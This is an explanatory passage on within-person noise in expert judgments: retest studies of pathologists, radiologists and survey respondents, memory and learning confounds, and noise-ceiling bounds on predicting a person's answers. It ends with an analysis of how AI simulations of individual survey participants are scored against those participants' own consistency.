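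Records also provide some evidence. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite research by Uri Simonsohn, who found that the weather affected how much weight reviewers of college applications gave to academic qualities. Like the court records, this suggests that irrelevant circumstances influence reviewers, but it doesn't show how often one reviewer would reverse a decision on the same application.

Reviewing is harder to retest than pathology because papers are distinctive. A reviewer who spent an afternoon on a paper will probably recognise it six months later, and may by then have heard what other people thought of it. Abstracts and one-page proposals would be easier to repeat, especially if the investigator hid them in a large batch. But a reviewer may be less consistent on full papers than on abstracts, because there is much more to check. A reviewer who finds a serious mistake in a proof one day might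 miss it on another.

There is even less evidence on how consistently researchers repeat the judgments they make in their own work. The software experiment is relevant to one part of these judgments, since a researcher choosing between projects has to guess how long each will take. But she also has to judge whether the question matters and whether the method will work, and we can't infer from the software estimates how consistently she would do that.

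*Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* examines a task closer to research judgment. Four experts estimated correlations for young people with autism and for young people with other diagnoses. The investigators sent them the same questionnaire by post four and a half months later, and three replied. For autism, agreement between their two sets of answers was very low, at 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But with only three people, the uncertainty interval ran from -0.27 to 1.00, so the result is compatible with almost any level of consistency.

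Some answers also suggest that the experts had trouble with the questionnaire itself. One expert skipped questions. The other two answered one question about the young people with other diagnoses in a way that implied negative correlations, which contradicted their other answers in the same questionnaire. They may have misread the question the second time rather than changed their minds about the subject.

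## Whether a changed answer is really noise

The calculations for the researcher and her 50 proposals treated her two scores for a proposal as interchangeable, each combining the same stable judgment with independent noise. Both assumptions can fail, because people may remember their first answer or change their mind for a good reason.

These two problems distort the measured spread in opposite directions. Call the standard deviation of her noise σ, the correlation between her noise in the two rounds r, and the change in her stable judgment of a proposal d. When an investigator estimates the variance of her noise from the two rounds, the result will on average be

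σ² × (1 − r) + (average of d²) / 2

Her true noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. If she half-remembers her first scores, so that r is 0.5, the investigator will estimate it at about 0.71 points. If she remembers nothing and has become stricter, marking every proposal one point lower, the estimate will be about 1.22. With both effects, the errors happen to cancel and the estimate is 1. The investigator can easily spot a uniform shift because her average score falls, but a change that raises some scores and lowers others looks just like noise.

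### Remembering the first answer

Experts can remember many of the cases in a test. In *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015), three pathologists looked at a set of slides and later diagnosed 120 slides, 60 of which were repeats from the first set. They correctly recalled 40% of the repeats after two weeks and 31% after four.

How much of this was real memory depends on how often they also thought they remembered new slides. *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026) measured both for chest X-rays. After a typical gap of about 35 hours, radiologists said they remembered half of the patients they had seen before, but also a fifth of those they had not. The repeats were follow-up X-rays of the same patients, so identical images might have been easier to recognise.

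Someone who recognises a case won't necessarily remember what they said about it. If they do remember, they will probably tend to repeat it, which makes the spread too small.

Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, cite earlier findings that memory for medical images is slightly better than chance after a few minutes to a few days, and that people have no conscious memory of them after 50 days. They examined 68 radiology experiments that memory could have affected and found that the median gap between readings was only 14 days.

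The pathologists who reread skin and breast biopsies waited at least eight or nine months, which is probably long enough to forget their first diagnoses. Brunyé, Konold and colleagues, in *Do physicians remember cases?*, gave 48 trainee pathologists five breast biopsies they had seen 9 to 39 months earlier and five new ones. They found no significant difference between the old and new biopsies in how long the trainees took, how confident they were or how difficult they found them. However, these measures might not reveal a slight lean towards the earlier diagnosis.

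### Learning and changed circumstances

Learning usually makes the spread too large. In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues reanalysed two sets of repeated readings. In one set, 13 radiologists and chiropractors read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and decided whether each showed a significant abnormality. They typically changed 13% of their diagnoses, and their median accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

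Because there were only two possible answers, every change either corrected a mistake or introduced one. If we treat these figures as the results of one typical reader, about 9% of the X-rays went from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. If the two readings were interchangeable, both kinds of change would be about equally common. So a good part of the 13% looks like improvement, although the reason is unclear.

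For the other set, 102 radiologists each read 109 mammograms and decided which women to call back for more tests. Three to nine months later they each read 110 mammograms, 46 or 58 of which they had read the first time. They typically changed 21% of their decisions on the repeats. All the repeats came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years, so the rate could be different for women with cancer.

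These readings appear to come from a trial that tried to change how radiologists read mammograms, described in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation* (Geller, Bogart and colleagues, 2014). All the radiologists received a report comparing their first results with those of experts, and about 60% then attended a one-day course or worked through a training DVD. None of the 40 main teaching cases appeared in the second test, but the radiologists may well have applied what they had learned. The 21% could therefore include some deliberate changes of practice.

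Repeating a task can also change how people do it. In *Risky decision making*, a study of choices between gambles, many students preferred a gamble that was plainly worse than the alternative, but did so less often as the testing went on. Standards can shift without improving, too. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, radiologists rating the quality of CT scans increasingly disliked one type of computer-processed image as the reviews progressed.

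Unnoticed differences between the two tests can also make the spread look too large. *Validation of digital microscopy* recommends giving pathologists the same tissue sections, stains and patient information each time. A pathologist who sees a clearer stain the second time has good reason to give a different answer, so the change is not occasion noise.

The other cases in a set might also affect a radiologist's answer. In the trial by Geller and colleagues, nearly half of the radiologists started with a set containing 30 cancers, while everyone's second set contained 15. A doubtful mammogram may seem less worrying after several obvious cancers. If so, the changed answer would still count as occasion noise, because the other women's mammograms contain no information about this woman's health.

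### How long to wait

A longer wait gives people more time to forget their answers, but also more time to learn or change their standards. A retest after one day may therefore underestimate a person's occasion noise, and a retest after five years may overestimate it. The fingerprint examiners were slightly less consistent after seven months than after about a week. Fading memory or changing standards could explain this, and the figures can't show which.

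More repetitions can help separate noise from real change. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe a method for studying choices between gambles, in which each person faces the same choice at least twice in every session. The method treats reversals within a short session as random errors, and any extra reversals between sessions as real changes of preference.

Suppose someone answers against their current preference 10% of the time. If asked the same question twice in one session, they will give different answers 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If their real preference also changes on one question in eight between sessions, their answers from different sessions will differ 26% of the time. An investigator who had only the 26% figure and assumed it was all noise would estimate the error rate at about 15%.

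This only works if people don't remember their answers within a session. That is plausible for a long series of similar gambles, but much less so for research proposals.

In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) looked for such changes in data from 18 people who had each made the same ten choices between gambles 20 times. Fifteen of them tended to reverse more choices between repetitions that were further apart. For eight of the 18, there was significant evidence that their answers were not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

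Other researchers dispute these tests because their false-alarm rate is unclear. If Birnbaum is right, though, people's preferences can drift gradually, so there is no single within-person spread. The spread would depend on how long the investigator waited before asking again.

### Choosing differently on purpose

Some people change their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries. The students knew they would be paid for only one randomly selected choice, so they could not reduce their risk by combining payoffs from different lotteries.

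In the first part of the experiment, the same questions came up several times, far apart and without warning. As many as 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one repeated question. In a later part, the students answered each question three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would, and 71% still gave different answers to at least one question, which forgetting or learning can hardly explain.

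Nearly all the variation came from questions where neither lottery was clearly better. One of these questions was a choice between a lottery with equal chances of 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens and one with equal chances of 19, 32, 38 or 86, which were worth the same on average. When this question appeared three times in a row, 38% of the students varied their answers. Only 6% varied their answers to either of the questions with a clearly better lottery.

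Of the students who reported varying their answers, 79% said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. In the first part, students could sometimes pay a token worth five cents to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate choice was the main cause. They acknowledge that their data cannot rule out preferences that fluctuate from moment to moment, and the students may have made up their reasons afterwards. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran an experiment on why people choose mixtures of two options. Random variation in choice explained most cases, while a taste for hedging and the lack of a settled preference explained few.

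A researcher who thinks two projects are equally promising might pick one this week and the other next week. A test-retest study would record a reversal even though her opinion of the projects had not changed, so the variation in her answers would make her judgment look less reliable than it is. A pathologist seems to have no similar reason to switch between diagnoses of the same biopsy, since each patient needs one correct diagnosis.

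If she recognised the question and alternated on purpose, she would reverse her choice every time, whereas if she tossed a coin, she would reverse it only half the time. An investigator could reduce this problem by letting her answer "either", much as Agranov and Ortoleva let students choose a coin toss.

### Sampling the evidence

People who aren't learning, drifting or hedging could still contradict themselves if they considered only part of the evidence each time. Litvinova and colleagues explore this idea with a model by the psychologist Asher Koriat.

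In the model, an expert chooses between two answers, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". The expert draws a fixed, odd number of cues, either from the case or from memory, and picks the answer that most of them support. When the case comes up again, the expert draws a new sample, which may support the other answer. The model assumes that the expert has forgotten the first decision or doesn't realise that the case is the same.

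Let P be the chance that the expert reaches the correct decision on a case. The expert can reverse it by being right and then wrong, or wrong and then right. Each of these has a probability of P(1 − P), so

chance of a reversal = 2P(1 − P)

If P is 0.5, the expert will reverse the decision half the time. If P is 0.8, the chance of a reversal is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Even an expert who is right about a case 95% of the time has a 9.5% chance of giving two different answers if asked twice.

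The formula is symmetrical, so an expert who is right only 5% of the time will also reverse just 9.5% of decisions. On a misleading case, people can be very consistent and nearly always wrong.

P depends on how clearly the evidence points one way and how many cues the expert draws. If each cue has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer and the expert draws five, the majority is right 68% of the time and the chance of a reversal is 43%. Drawing nine cues reduces that chance only to 39%. With five cues that each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance of a reversal is 11%.

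Under the model, experts should also be less confident, disagree with each other more and reverse their own decisions more often when the evidence is mixed. For example, an expert whose five cues all point the same way will feel surer than one whose cues split three to two.

Litvinova and colleagues found this pattern in both mammograms and spine X-rays. Experts reversed their answers most often on cases where they had disagreed with one another in the first round and where their average confidence was low. They were also less confident about cases that divided their colleagues, even though they didn't know their colleagues' answers.

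For mammograms, the pattern clearly held even when most of the radiologists were wrong. The evidence was weaker for the spine X-rays because the majority was rarely wrong about them. In both sets, the rate of reversals varied much more between cases than between experts.

The simplest form of the model treats all experts as identical, which is unrealistic. Suppose 80% of experts say "cancer" about a particular image. If they are identical, each has an 80% chance of saying it on any occasion, and 32% will change their answer in a second reading. But perhaps 80% of them would always say "cancer" and the other 20% never would, in which case nobody will change their answer.

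The experts who reread biopsies and fingerprints were probably in between, because they agreed with themselves more often than with each other but still changed many answers. We therefore can't calculate how often one expert will reverse a decision just from how much the group disagrees.

Litvinova and colleagues mention that the pattern may also not apply to decision rules that check facts in a fixed order, like those Dhami fitted to the magistrates' decisions.

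### Averaging two answers from one person

If changed answers contain random error, averaging them should cancel some of it. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported that the average of two guesses by the same person was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was greater when people made their second guess three weeks later rather than immediately.

Part of this benefit is a mathematical certainty. For any two guesses,

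squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (difference between the guesses)² / 4

Suppose the right answer is 50 and someone guesses 40 and then 54. The squared errors are 100 and 16, which average 58. The average guess is 47, and its squared error is 9. The difference between 58 and 9 is 49, which is a quarter of the squared gap between the two guesses (14²).

Averaging therefore beats picking one of the two guesses at random whenever they differ, whatever the reason. The formula also suggests why waiting three weeks helped. People who guess again immediately probably remember their first guess and stay close to it, so averaging cancels less error.

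However, if people had learned a lot between guesses, their second guesses would be much better than their first, and also better than the average of the two. McGraw Hill's *Crowd Within Effects Activities*, a set of statistics exercises based on a replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment, shows that the average had a significantly smaller squared error than either the first or the second guesses. So learning was not the main reason the guesses differed. Random error would explain the result, but so would changes of mind that made people no more accurate overall.

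We can't average "cancer" and "no cancer", but we can choose the answer the expert was more confident about. When Litvinova and colleagues did this for the cases with conflicting diagnoses, they got better results than by choosing at random. For the mammograms, the method also beat always using the first diagnosis and always using the second. For the spine X-rays, it beat always using the first but not always using the second, presumably because the second diagnoses were already more accurate. Two conflicting answers from an expert are therefore not fully interchangeable if we know how confident the expert was in each.

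Averaging one person's guesses removes occasion noise but not errors the person makes every time. In three large guessing contests outside the laboratory, the average of many guesses by one person was barely more accurate than the average of one guess from each of two people.

This gives a rough idea of how large the noise was. Averaging many guesses by one person leaves all of that person's lasting error and almost none of the noise. Averaging single guesses by two people halves the variance from both lasting error and noise, assuming their errors are independent apart from any bias everyone shares. The two methods can be about equally accurate only if lasting personal error and occasion noise have about the same variance.

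Occasion noise would then account for about half of the variance between different people's single guesses. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suggest that its share is usually much smaller in professional judgments. This may be because professionals have more settled habits and opinions about their work than people have about the answers in a guessing contest.

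## Whether a person's self-agreement limits how well they can be predicted

Averaging two guesses by the same person helps because some of the noise cancels out. For much the same reason, a predictor can match a person's answers better than the person does when answering again. When the researcher scores a proposal a second time, her new score contains fresh noise, which makes it a worse guide to her first score than her stable judgment would be.

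### Predicting a score

Her first score for a proposal is s + e₁ and her second is s + e₂, where s is her stable judgment and e₁ and e₂ are occasion noise. The second score therefore misses the first by e₁ − e₂. Each noise term has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the root-mean-square miss is the same 1.41 points as before.

A system that has learned her stable judgments and always predicts s misses her first score by e₁, so its root-mean-square error is 1 point. No system that sees only the proposal can do better, because nothing in the proposal reveals whether she was feeling generous that day.

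A real system would get some of her stable judgments wrong. If its prediction differs from s by b, then

mean squared miss = average of b² + 1

If an expert's scores typically vary by one point around her stable judgments, a system that is typically half a point off those judgments will miss her single scores by √1.25, or about 1.12 points. Her own second score would miss by √2, or about 1.41 points, so it is the better guide only when the system is typically more than one point off her stable judgments. A system that misses her scores by 1.41 points could therefore be a perfect copy of her, noise included, or a steady system that is typically one point off her stable judgments.

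Even someone with only one of her old scores can match her next score slightly better than she matches herself. Suppose her average for all proposals is 5, and she once gave this one a 9. Noise probably explains part of that high score, so the best guess for her next score is 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2. Such guesses miss by 1.34 points, compared with 1.41 for repeating the old score.

### The missing square root

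The same holds for correlations. Her stable judgments have a standard deviation of 2, and her single scores have a standard deviation of √5. Because the noise is unrelated to anything else, the covariance between them equals the variance of the stable judgments, which is 4. Their correlation is therefore 4 / (2 × √5), or about 0.89, which is the square root of her retest correlation of 0.80.

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a blog post about predicting the activity of neurons, proves that no predictor can beat this. A predictor that sees only the case cannot covary with the noise, so all of its covariance with the scores has to come from the stable part. The covariance of two quantities is at most the product of their standard deviations, and it reaches that maximum only when one is a straight-line function of the other. The best predictor is therefore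 the stable judgment itself, or a rescaled version of it, and

highest possible correlation = √(retest correlation)

Researchers who compare computer models with brain recordings call this limit the noise ceiling, and they often leave out the square root. Van Bree and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* that split-half reliability, the correlation between two halves of a set of repeated measurements, is the maximum share of the variance that a model could explain. The maximum correlation is its square root. Their literature review suggests that most researchers who use split-half reliability as a ceiling treat it as the maximum correlation, which makes their models look closer to perfect than they are.

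Suppose a system's predictions correlate 0.80 with the researcher's single scores, the same as her retest correlation. The system explains 0.80², or 64%, of the variance in her scores, when 80% is possible. Anyone who took her retest correlation as the ceiling would wrongly conclude that the system had nothing left to learn.

The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Decision-margin consistency*, asked 45 people to sort briefly shown images into 16 categories, and showed them each image twice. Being right the first time correlated 0.55 with being right the second time. Alvarez and Konkle squared this correlation and attributed up to 69% of the variance in single answers to noise. But squaring a correlation gives the stable share of the variance when the predictor is free of noise, and here both sets of answers were noisy. The stable share is 0.55, which leaves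 45% for noise and puts the ceiling at √0.55, or 0.74.

### Copying the noise as well

An emulation could also try to reproduce the researcher's variability, by giving a proposal 6 on one run and 7.5 on another, just as she might. This makes it a worse predictor of her single scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares models with people's ratings of how authentic images look, gives a ceiling for the case where both sides are noisy:

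highest possible correlation ≈ √(human reliability × model reliability)

The paper estimates a model's reliability from how well the predictions of ten variants of the model correlate with each other. If the emulation is exactly as noisy as the researcher, the formula gives √(0.80 × 0.80), or 0.80. The emulation then matches her first scores as well as her own second scores do, because its scores and her second scores come from the same distribution and contain no information about the noise in the first round.

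Yes-or-no answers show this more clearly. Suppose she would recommend funding a certain proposal on 80% of occasions. By the earlier formula for reversals, she contradicts herself 32% of the time and agrees with herself 68%. A system that always answers yes will match her 80% of the time.

If the system instead says yes with probability q, it will match her with probability

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

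This rises steadily with q, so the system matches her best by always saying yes. When q is 0.8 and the system says yes exactly as often as she does, it matches her only 68% of the time.

However, the system that always says yes overstates how often she would say yes. Out of 100 proposals like this one, she would recommend about 80, while the system would recommend all 100. The emulation that samples from her spread would also recommend about 80, though not the same 80. A language model can work either way, depending on whether it gives its most likely answer or draws one at random.

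The steady system's advantage also depends on how undecided she is. It is largest when she would say yes 75% of the time, where the system matches her answer 75% of the time and she matches herself 62.5% of the time. There is no advantage if she would always say yes, since both match every time, or if she is evenly split, since both match half the time.

### The bounds for a whole set of cases

A test-retest study usually reports one self-agreement figure for many cases, some easy and some hard. In 2006 the vision scientists Peter Neri and Dennis Levi worked out what such a figure implies about the highest accuracy that predictions of a person's judgments can reach.

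For each case, let d be how much more often the person gives their usual answer than the other one. If they say yes 80% of the time, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It is 1 if they never waver and 0 if they might as well toss a coin. For any one case,

best predictor's match = (1 + d) / 2

self-agreement = (1 + d²) / 2

With d at 0.6, these come to 80% and 68%, as before. For a whole set of cases, we replace d and d² with their averages. Since d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, so the ceiling can't be lower than the person's self-agreement. And since the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, the average of d can't be more than the square root of the average of d². If a is the self-agreement for the whole set, the average of d² is 2a − 1. Putting these together,

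a ≤ prediction ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a self-agreement of 80%, the ceiling is somewhere between 80% and 89%.

Suppose a person who judges the same cases twice gives the same answer about 80% of the time. If they are certain about 60% of the cases and toss a coin on the other 40%, a predictor can be right at most 80% of the time, because it can match only half of the coin tosses on average. If every case is equally hard and they give their usual answer to each one about 89% of the time, the ceiling is 89%. It is higher than their self-agreement because a predictor that always gives the usual answer is wrong only when the person departs from it on one occasion, whereas the person's two answers can differ because of a lapse on either occasion.

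The researcher falls between these extremes when she recommends the better half of her proposals. Her self-agreement was 79.5%, so the ceiling on predicting her recommendations could be as high as 88.4%. If her scores follow the assumed bell curves, a system that reproduced her stable judgments would match about 85% of her recommendations.

Even when reversals are concentrated on a few cases, as they were for the fingerprint examiners, the limit on prediction accuracy depends on how strongly the person favors one answer in those cases. Suppose someone repeats 90% of their decisions. If they are equally likely to give either answer on 20% of cases and are certain about the rest, the limit is 90%. If they instead favor one answer three to one on about 27% of cases and are certain about the rest, it is 93%. Because self-agreement is the same in both, it would take several more answers per case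 to tell which better describes the person.

With n options to choose from, the lower bound is still a, and the upper bound becomes

(1 + √((n − 1)(na − 1))) / n

The person reaches the upper bound if every case is equally hard and their less common answers are spread evenly over the other options. They reach the lower bound if, in each case, they either always give the same answer or choose evenly among two or more options.

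The table applies these bounds to three of the medical studies, treating the experts' two answers as independent.

| Judgment | Options | Self-agreement | Range for the prediction ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin biopsies | 5 | 67% | 67% to 81% |
| Mammograms | 2 | 79% | 79% to 88% |
| Spine X-rays | 2 | 87% | 87% to 93% |

A system that matched 75% of a typical pathologist's skin diagnoses would therefore be well within what is possible, even though the pathologist would match only 67% of them on a second reading. The X-ray readers became more accurate between rounds, so their range is less reliable.

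### Double-pass experiments

The best tests of these limits come from vision research, where investigators can repeat hundreds of trials without participants noticing. In these double-pass experiments, people work through a long series of images or sounds, then repeat the same series.

Repeating the same trials separates variation caused by the images from variation caused by noise in the observer, which look alike in a single pass. In *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, people judged which of two patches from photographs looked farther away, with each patch on screen for a quarter of a second. All the photographs within a pass were different, so answers for the same depth could vary for either reason. Each pass used the same photographs, so only the observer's noise could change an answer from one pass to the next.

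People often contradict themselves in tasks like these. On difficult two-choice trials, they typically repeat about three answers in four, compared with two in four by chance. Neri's earlier measurements, from 40 people across a wide range of visual and auditory tasks, put the average ceiling for predicting such choices between about 70% and 84%. Those tasks were deliberately hard, so we can infer little from these numbers about experts doing ordinary work.

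*The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* (Neri, 2015) compares people's answers with a model's, trial by trial. On each trial, observers saw two brief displays full of visual noise and chose the one that contained a faint striped patch. In some blocks of 100 trials, the last 50 repeated the first 50 in a different order.

Neri estimated a template of what each observer was looking for from how random patterns in the noise had swayed their choices. The model then compared both displays with this template and picked the closer match. Its agreement with the observers fell within the range that Neri and Levi's bounds give for the best possible model. The bottom of that range is the observers' agreement with themselves, so this simple rule could predict people's choices about as well as, or somewhat better than, their own choices on a second viewing of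 the same displays.

*Modeling second-order boundary perception* examines how people see edges marked by texture instead of brightness. The researchers trained models of five observers on 3,000 images each, then compared the models' answers with the observers' on 1,000 separate images that each observer had judged twice. For the two better types of model, model-observer agreement typically differed from the observer's self-agreement by only about one or two percentage points.

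None of these differences was statistically significant, but five observers are too few for that to mean much. A paired rank test on five people can't give a p-value below about 0.06, even if all five differ in the same direction, and several comparisons reached that minimum. The study also describes self-agreement as an upper bound on the models' performance, but by Neri and Levi's result it is the lowest value that bound could have, so the models may still have had room to improve.

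Investigators can use the same method for judgments with no right answer. *The double-pass correlation* describes a task in which people rated how similar the two colours in each of 81 pairs looked, using a four-point scale, and then rated all the pairs again. The investigators wanted to know how many repeated pairs they needed for a stable estimate of a person's consistency. The number of repeated items matters for the researcher too, because with only two rounds of 50 proposals, a measured retest correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.67 to 0.88, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.94.

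### What more repeats can do

A predictor can still match her single answers only up to a limit. Collecting more data does not raise that limit, but more answers from her bring the predictor closer to it. The simplest predictor uses the average of her earlier scores for the same proposal or, for yes-or-no questions, her most common earlier answer. The table shows how well it would match her next answer, both for the proposal scores and for the case where she says yes 80% of the time.

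| Earlier answers to the same case | Root-mean-square miss | Correlation with next score | Match with next yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 68% |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 74% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 77% |
| 9 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 79% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.89 | 80% |

The first row shows her self-agreement, which is also the starting accuracy of a predictor that knows one of her earlier answers and predicts the same answer again. Most of the improvement comes from her first few repeat judgments.

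If we want to match the average of several of her scores instead of a single one, the ceiling itself rises. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the formula, which for the average of n scores is

highest possible correlation = √(stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance / n))

For the researcher, this is 0.89 with one score, 0.94 with two and 0.99 with ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of scores grows. So occasion noise limits how closely anyone can match what she says on a particular day, but in principle not how closely they can learn her stable judgment.

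Estimating how often a person gives each answer to a single case can take many repeats. Alvarez and Konkle calculate that if someone identifies a certain image correctly 75% of the time, it takes about 300 showings to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, and nobody will score the same research proposal that many times. But it takes far fewer repeats to find out which answer the person gives more often, and a predictor needs only that to match them as often as possible.

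A system can also average out noise across different cases. If she tends to mark proposals down when they lack a pilot study, the habit will show up across her 50 scores even though each score is noisy and no proposal appears twice. An emulation could therefore come closer to her scores than she would by scoring the same proposals again, even without any repeat data. This is also part of why simple models of experts sometimes outperform the experts.

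Machine learning researchers have had a similar argument about whether disagreement between people limits how well a system can perform. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports simulations in which systems agreed with one annotator, a person who labels their data, more than two annotators agreed with each other, which many assume is impossible. This happened especially when the annotators were noisy and followed different rules.

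An expert's stable judgment can still be wrong. If she always underrates theoretical work, a system that reaches the prediction ceiling will underrate it too.

### The assumptions behind the ceiling

These calculations assume that her answers on different occasions are independent. If she half-remembers her first scores, so that the noise in the two rounds has a correlation of 0.5, her retest correlation will be 0.90. Its square root would put the ceiling at 0.95, but a system that sees only the proposals still can't do better than 0.89.

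Memory can make the original claim true. Suppose she has no preference about a proposal and tosses a coin, but remembers the result and repeats it when asked again. She will agree with herself every time, while a system that hasn't seen her first answer will be right only half the time, so the lower bound fails. If she deliberately alternates between yes and no, the lower bound holds, but the upper bound is undefined because her self-agreement is zero and the formula then contains the square root of a negative number. A system that always said yes would still be right half the time.

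Some evidence suggests that independence can be a good approximation. In Alvarez and Konkle's experiment, the correlation between two people's results was 0.33 with one answer per image and 0.43 with the average of each person's two answers. The retest correlation was 0.55, so independent noise would produce the same rise. But a proposal is much easier to remember than the images in this experiment, which people saw only briefly.

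The calculations also assume that her stable judgments stay the same between rounds. Suppose they typically change by a point, some up and some down, with the same overall spread. Her retest correlation would fall to 0.70, suggesting a ceiling of 0.84, but a system that kept up with her views could still reach 0.89. Maier and colleagues call perfectly identical conditions an idealisation even for repeated brain recordings of one person, because their internal state can change. They find that the usual methods can underestimate the ceiling.

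Finally, the ceiling assumes that the system has no information about the occasion. Her noise can't be predicted from the proposal alone, but some of it may come from recordable circumstances, such as how late in the day she read the proposal or what she had read just before. If such circumstances explained half the variance of her noise, a system that had a record of them and modeled how they affected her could miss her scores by as little as 0.71 points, and its scores could correlate with hers at up to 0.95.

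## AI simulations of individuals scored against the person's own consistency

Survey researchers already judge AI simulations of people against how consistently those people answer the same questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 US adults and counted how often each simulation gave the same answers as the real person. They also asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later to measure their consistency. The paper first appeared in 2024, and a heavily revised version followed in November 2026.

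### Simulating a thousand people

Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer. It asked questions from an existing script, about topics from childhood to health, money and politics, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

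To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview transcript and told it to answer as the person would. They used GPT-4o at first and Claude Opus 5.5 for the 2026 version. For comparison, they built simulations from a few demographic facts, from the person's other survey answers, and from the interview and survey answers combined. They never gave the model the survey answer it had to predict.

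Some GSS questions were nearly the same as questions in the interview, such as whether the person was born in the United States. The 2026 version leaves out 27 of these, which lowers the accuracy of the interview simulations from 72.4% to 69.4%. The typical transcript contains the answers to about 10% of the remaining 150 questions and lets a reader infer the answers to another 30%. For instance, someone who has been on disability for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work.

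### Normalized accuracy

In the 2024 version, the interview simulations matched 68.85% of participants' GSS answers, and the participants repeated 81.25% of their own. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85. A value of 1 would mean that the simulations match people's answers as often as people repeat them.

It's reasonable to score a simulation against the person's own consistency, since it seems unfair to penalize it for missing an answer the person wouldn't give again. But the resulting ratio is easy to misread. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* reported that the people's and simulations' results were "85 percent identical", although nearly a third of the answers differed.

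The ratio also treats self-agreement as the best possible score, though a higher score is usually possible. In the 2026 version, self-agreement is 79.5%. If every question had four options, the formula from the previous section would put the prediction ceiling between 79.5% and about 89%. The number of options hardly changes the upper end of that range, which is 88% with two options and never goes far above 89% with more.

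The table compares the 2026 results with both ends of that range.

| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Relative to self-agreement (79.5%) | Relative to the highest possible ceiling (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | 39% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 67% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 68% |
| Simulation from interviews | 69.4% | 87% | 78% |
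| Simulation from interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 85% |

The combined simulation may have reached 92% of what is attainable, or only 82%. Two answers per person aren't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Another flaw of the ratio is that someone who knows nothing about a participant can score high. Giving the most common answer to every question reaches 75% of self-agreement. Measured from that point, the combined simulation covers about two-thirds of the distance to self-agreement and less than half of the distance to 89%.

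The fine-tuned model in the last row had an advantage over the others because the researchers trained it on other participants' interviews and surveys, including their answers to the questions it would have to predict. The same model, trained the same way but given only demographic facts, reached 62.2%, so most of its success depended on information about the individual. A much simpler statistical method, which combined decision trees and used no interviews, reached 72.6% after training on about 840 other people's answers to each question.

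On the 18 questions with unordered categories, the fine-tuned model matched 85.7% of people's answers, while people matched 86.0% of their own. Normalized accuracy would make the model look almost perfect, though there may still be something left to learn. In the 2026 version, Park and colleagues moved normalized accuracy to the supplement and reported raw accuracy next to self-agreement in the main text.

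### Simulations that hardly ever change their answers

The simulations were much more consistent than the people they imitated. When the researchers ran them twice for 200 of the participants, the simulations repeated 95% to 96% of their GSS answers, compared with 80% for the participants. In the economic games, they repeated 87% to 89% of their choices, compared with 53%.

Simulations this steady could in principle have agreed with people more than people agree with themselves, but they fell short because they were often wrong about what the person usually thinks.

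The 2026 version also includes a sounder comparison, based on correlations. For questions with ordered answers, such as "too little", "about right" and "too much", the combined simulation's answers correlated 0.64 with participants' answers. The participants' retest correlation was 0.76, which makes the highest possible correlation for a simulation the square root of 0.76, or 0.87. Park and colleagues divide by this square root and also correct for the simulation's own slight inconsistency, which gives 0.74. Dividing by 0.76 instead would overstate the result, at 0.84. For yes-or-no questions, the corrected figure is 0.82.

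These figures estimate how closely the simulation tracks people's stable answers. A correlation of 0.74 means the simulation accounts for about 55% of the variance in those answers, so it still misses much of what is individual and lasting about these people.

Part of the simulations' accuracy also seems to come from matching how people answered on one particular occasion. The survey answers used as input came from the same round as the answers the researchers wanted to predict. When they scored the simulations against the second round instead, accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the combined simulation, 1.6 for surveys alone and 0.9 for interviews alone, but only 0.1 for demographics.

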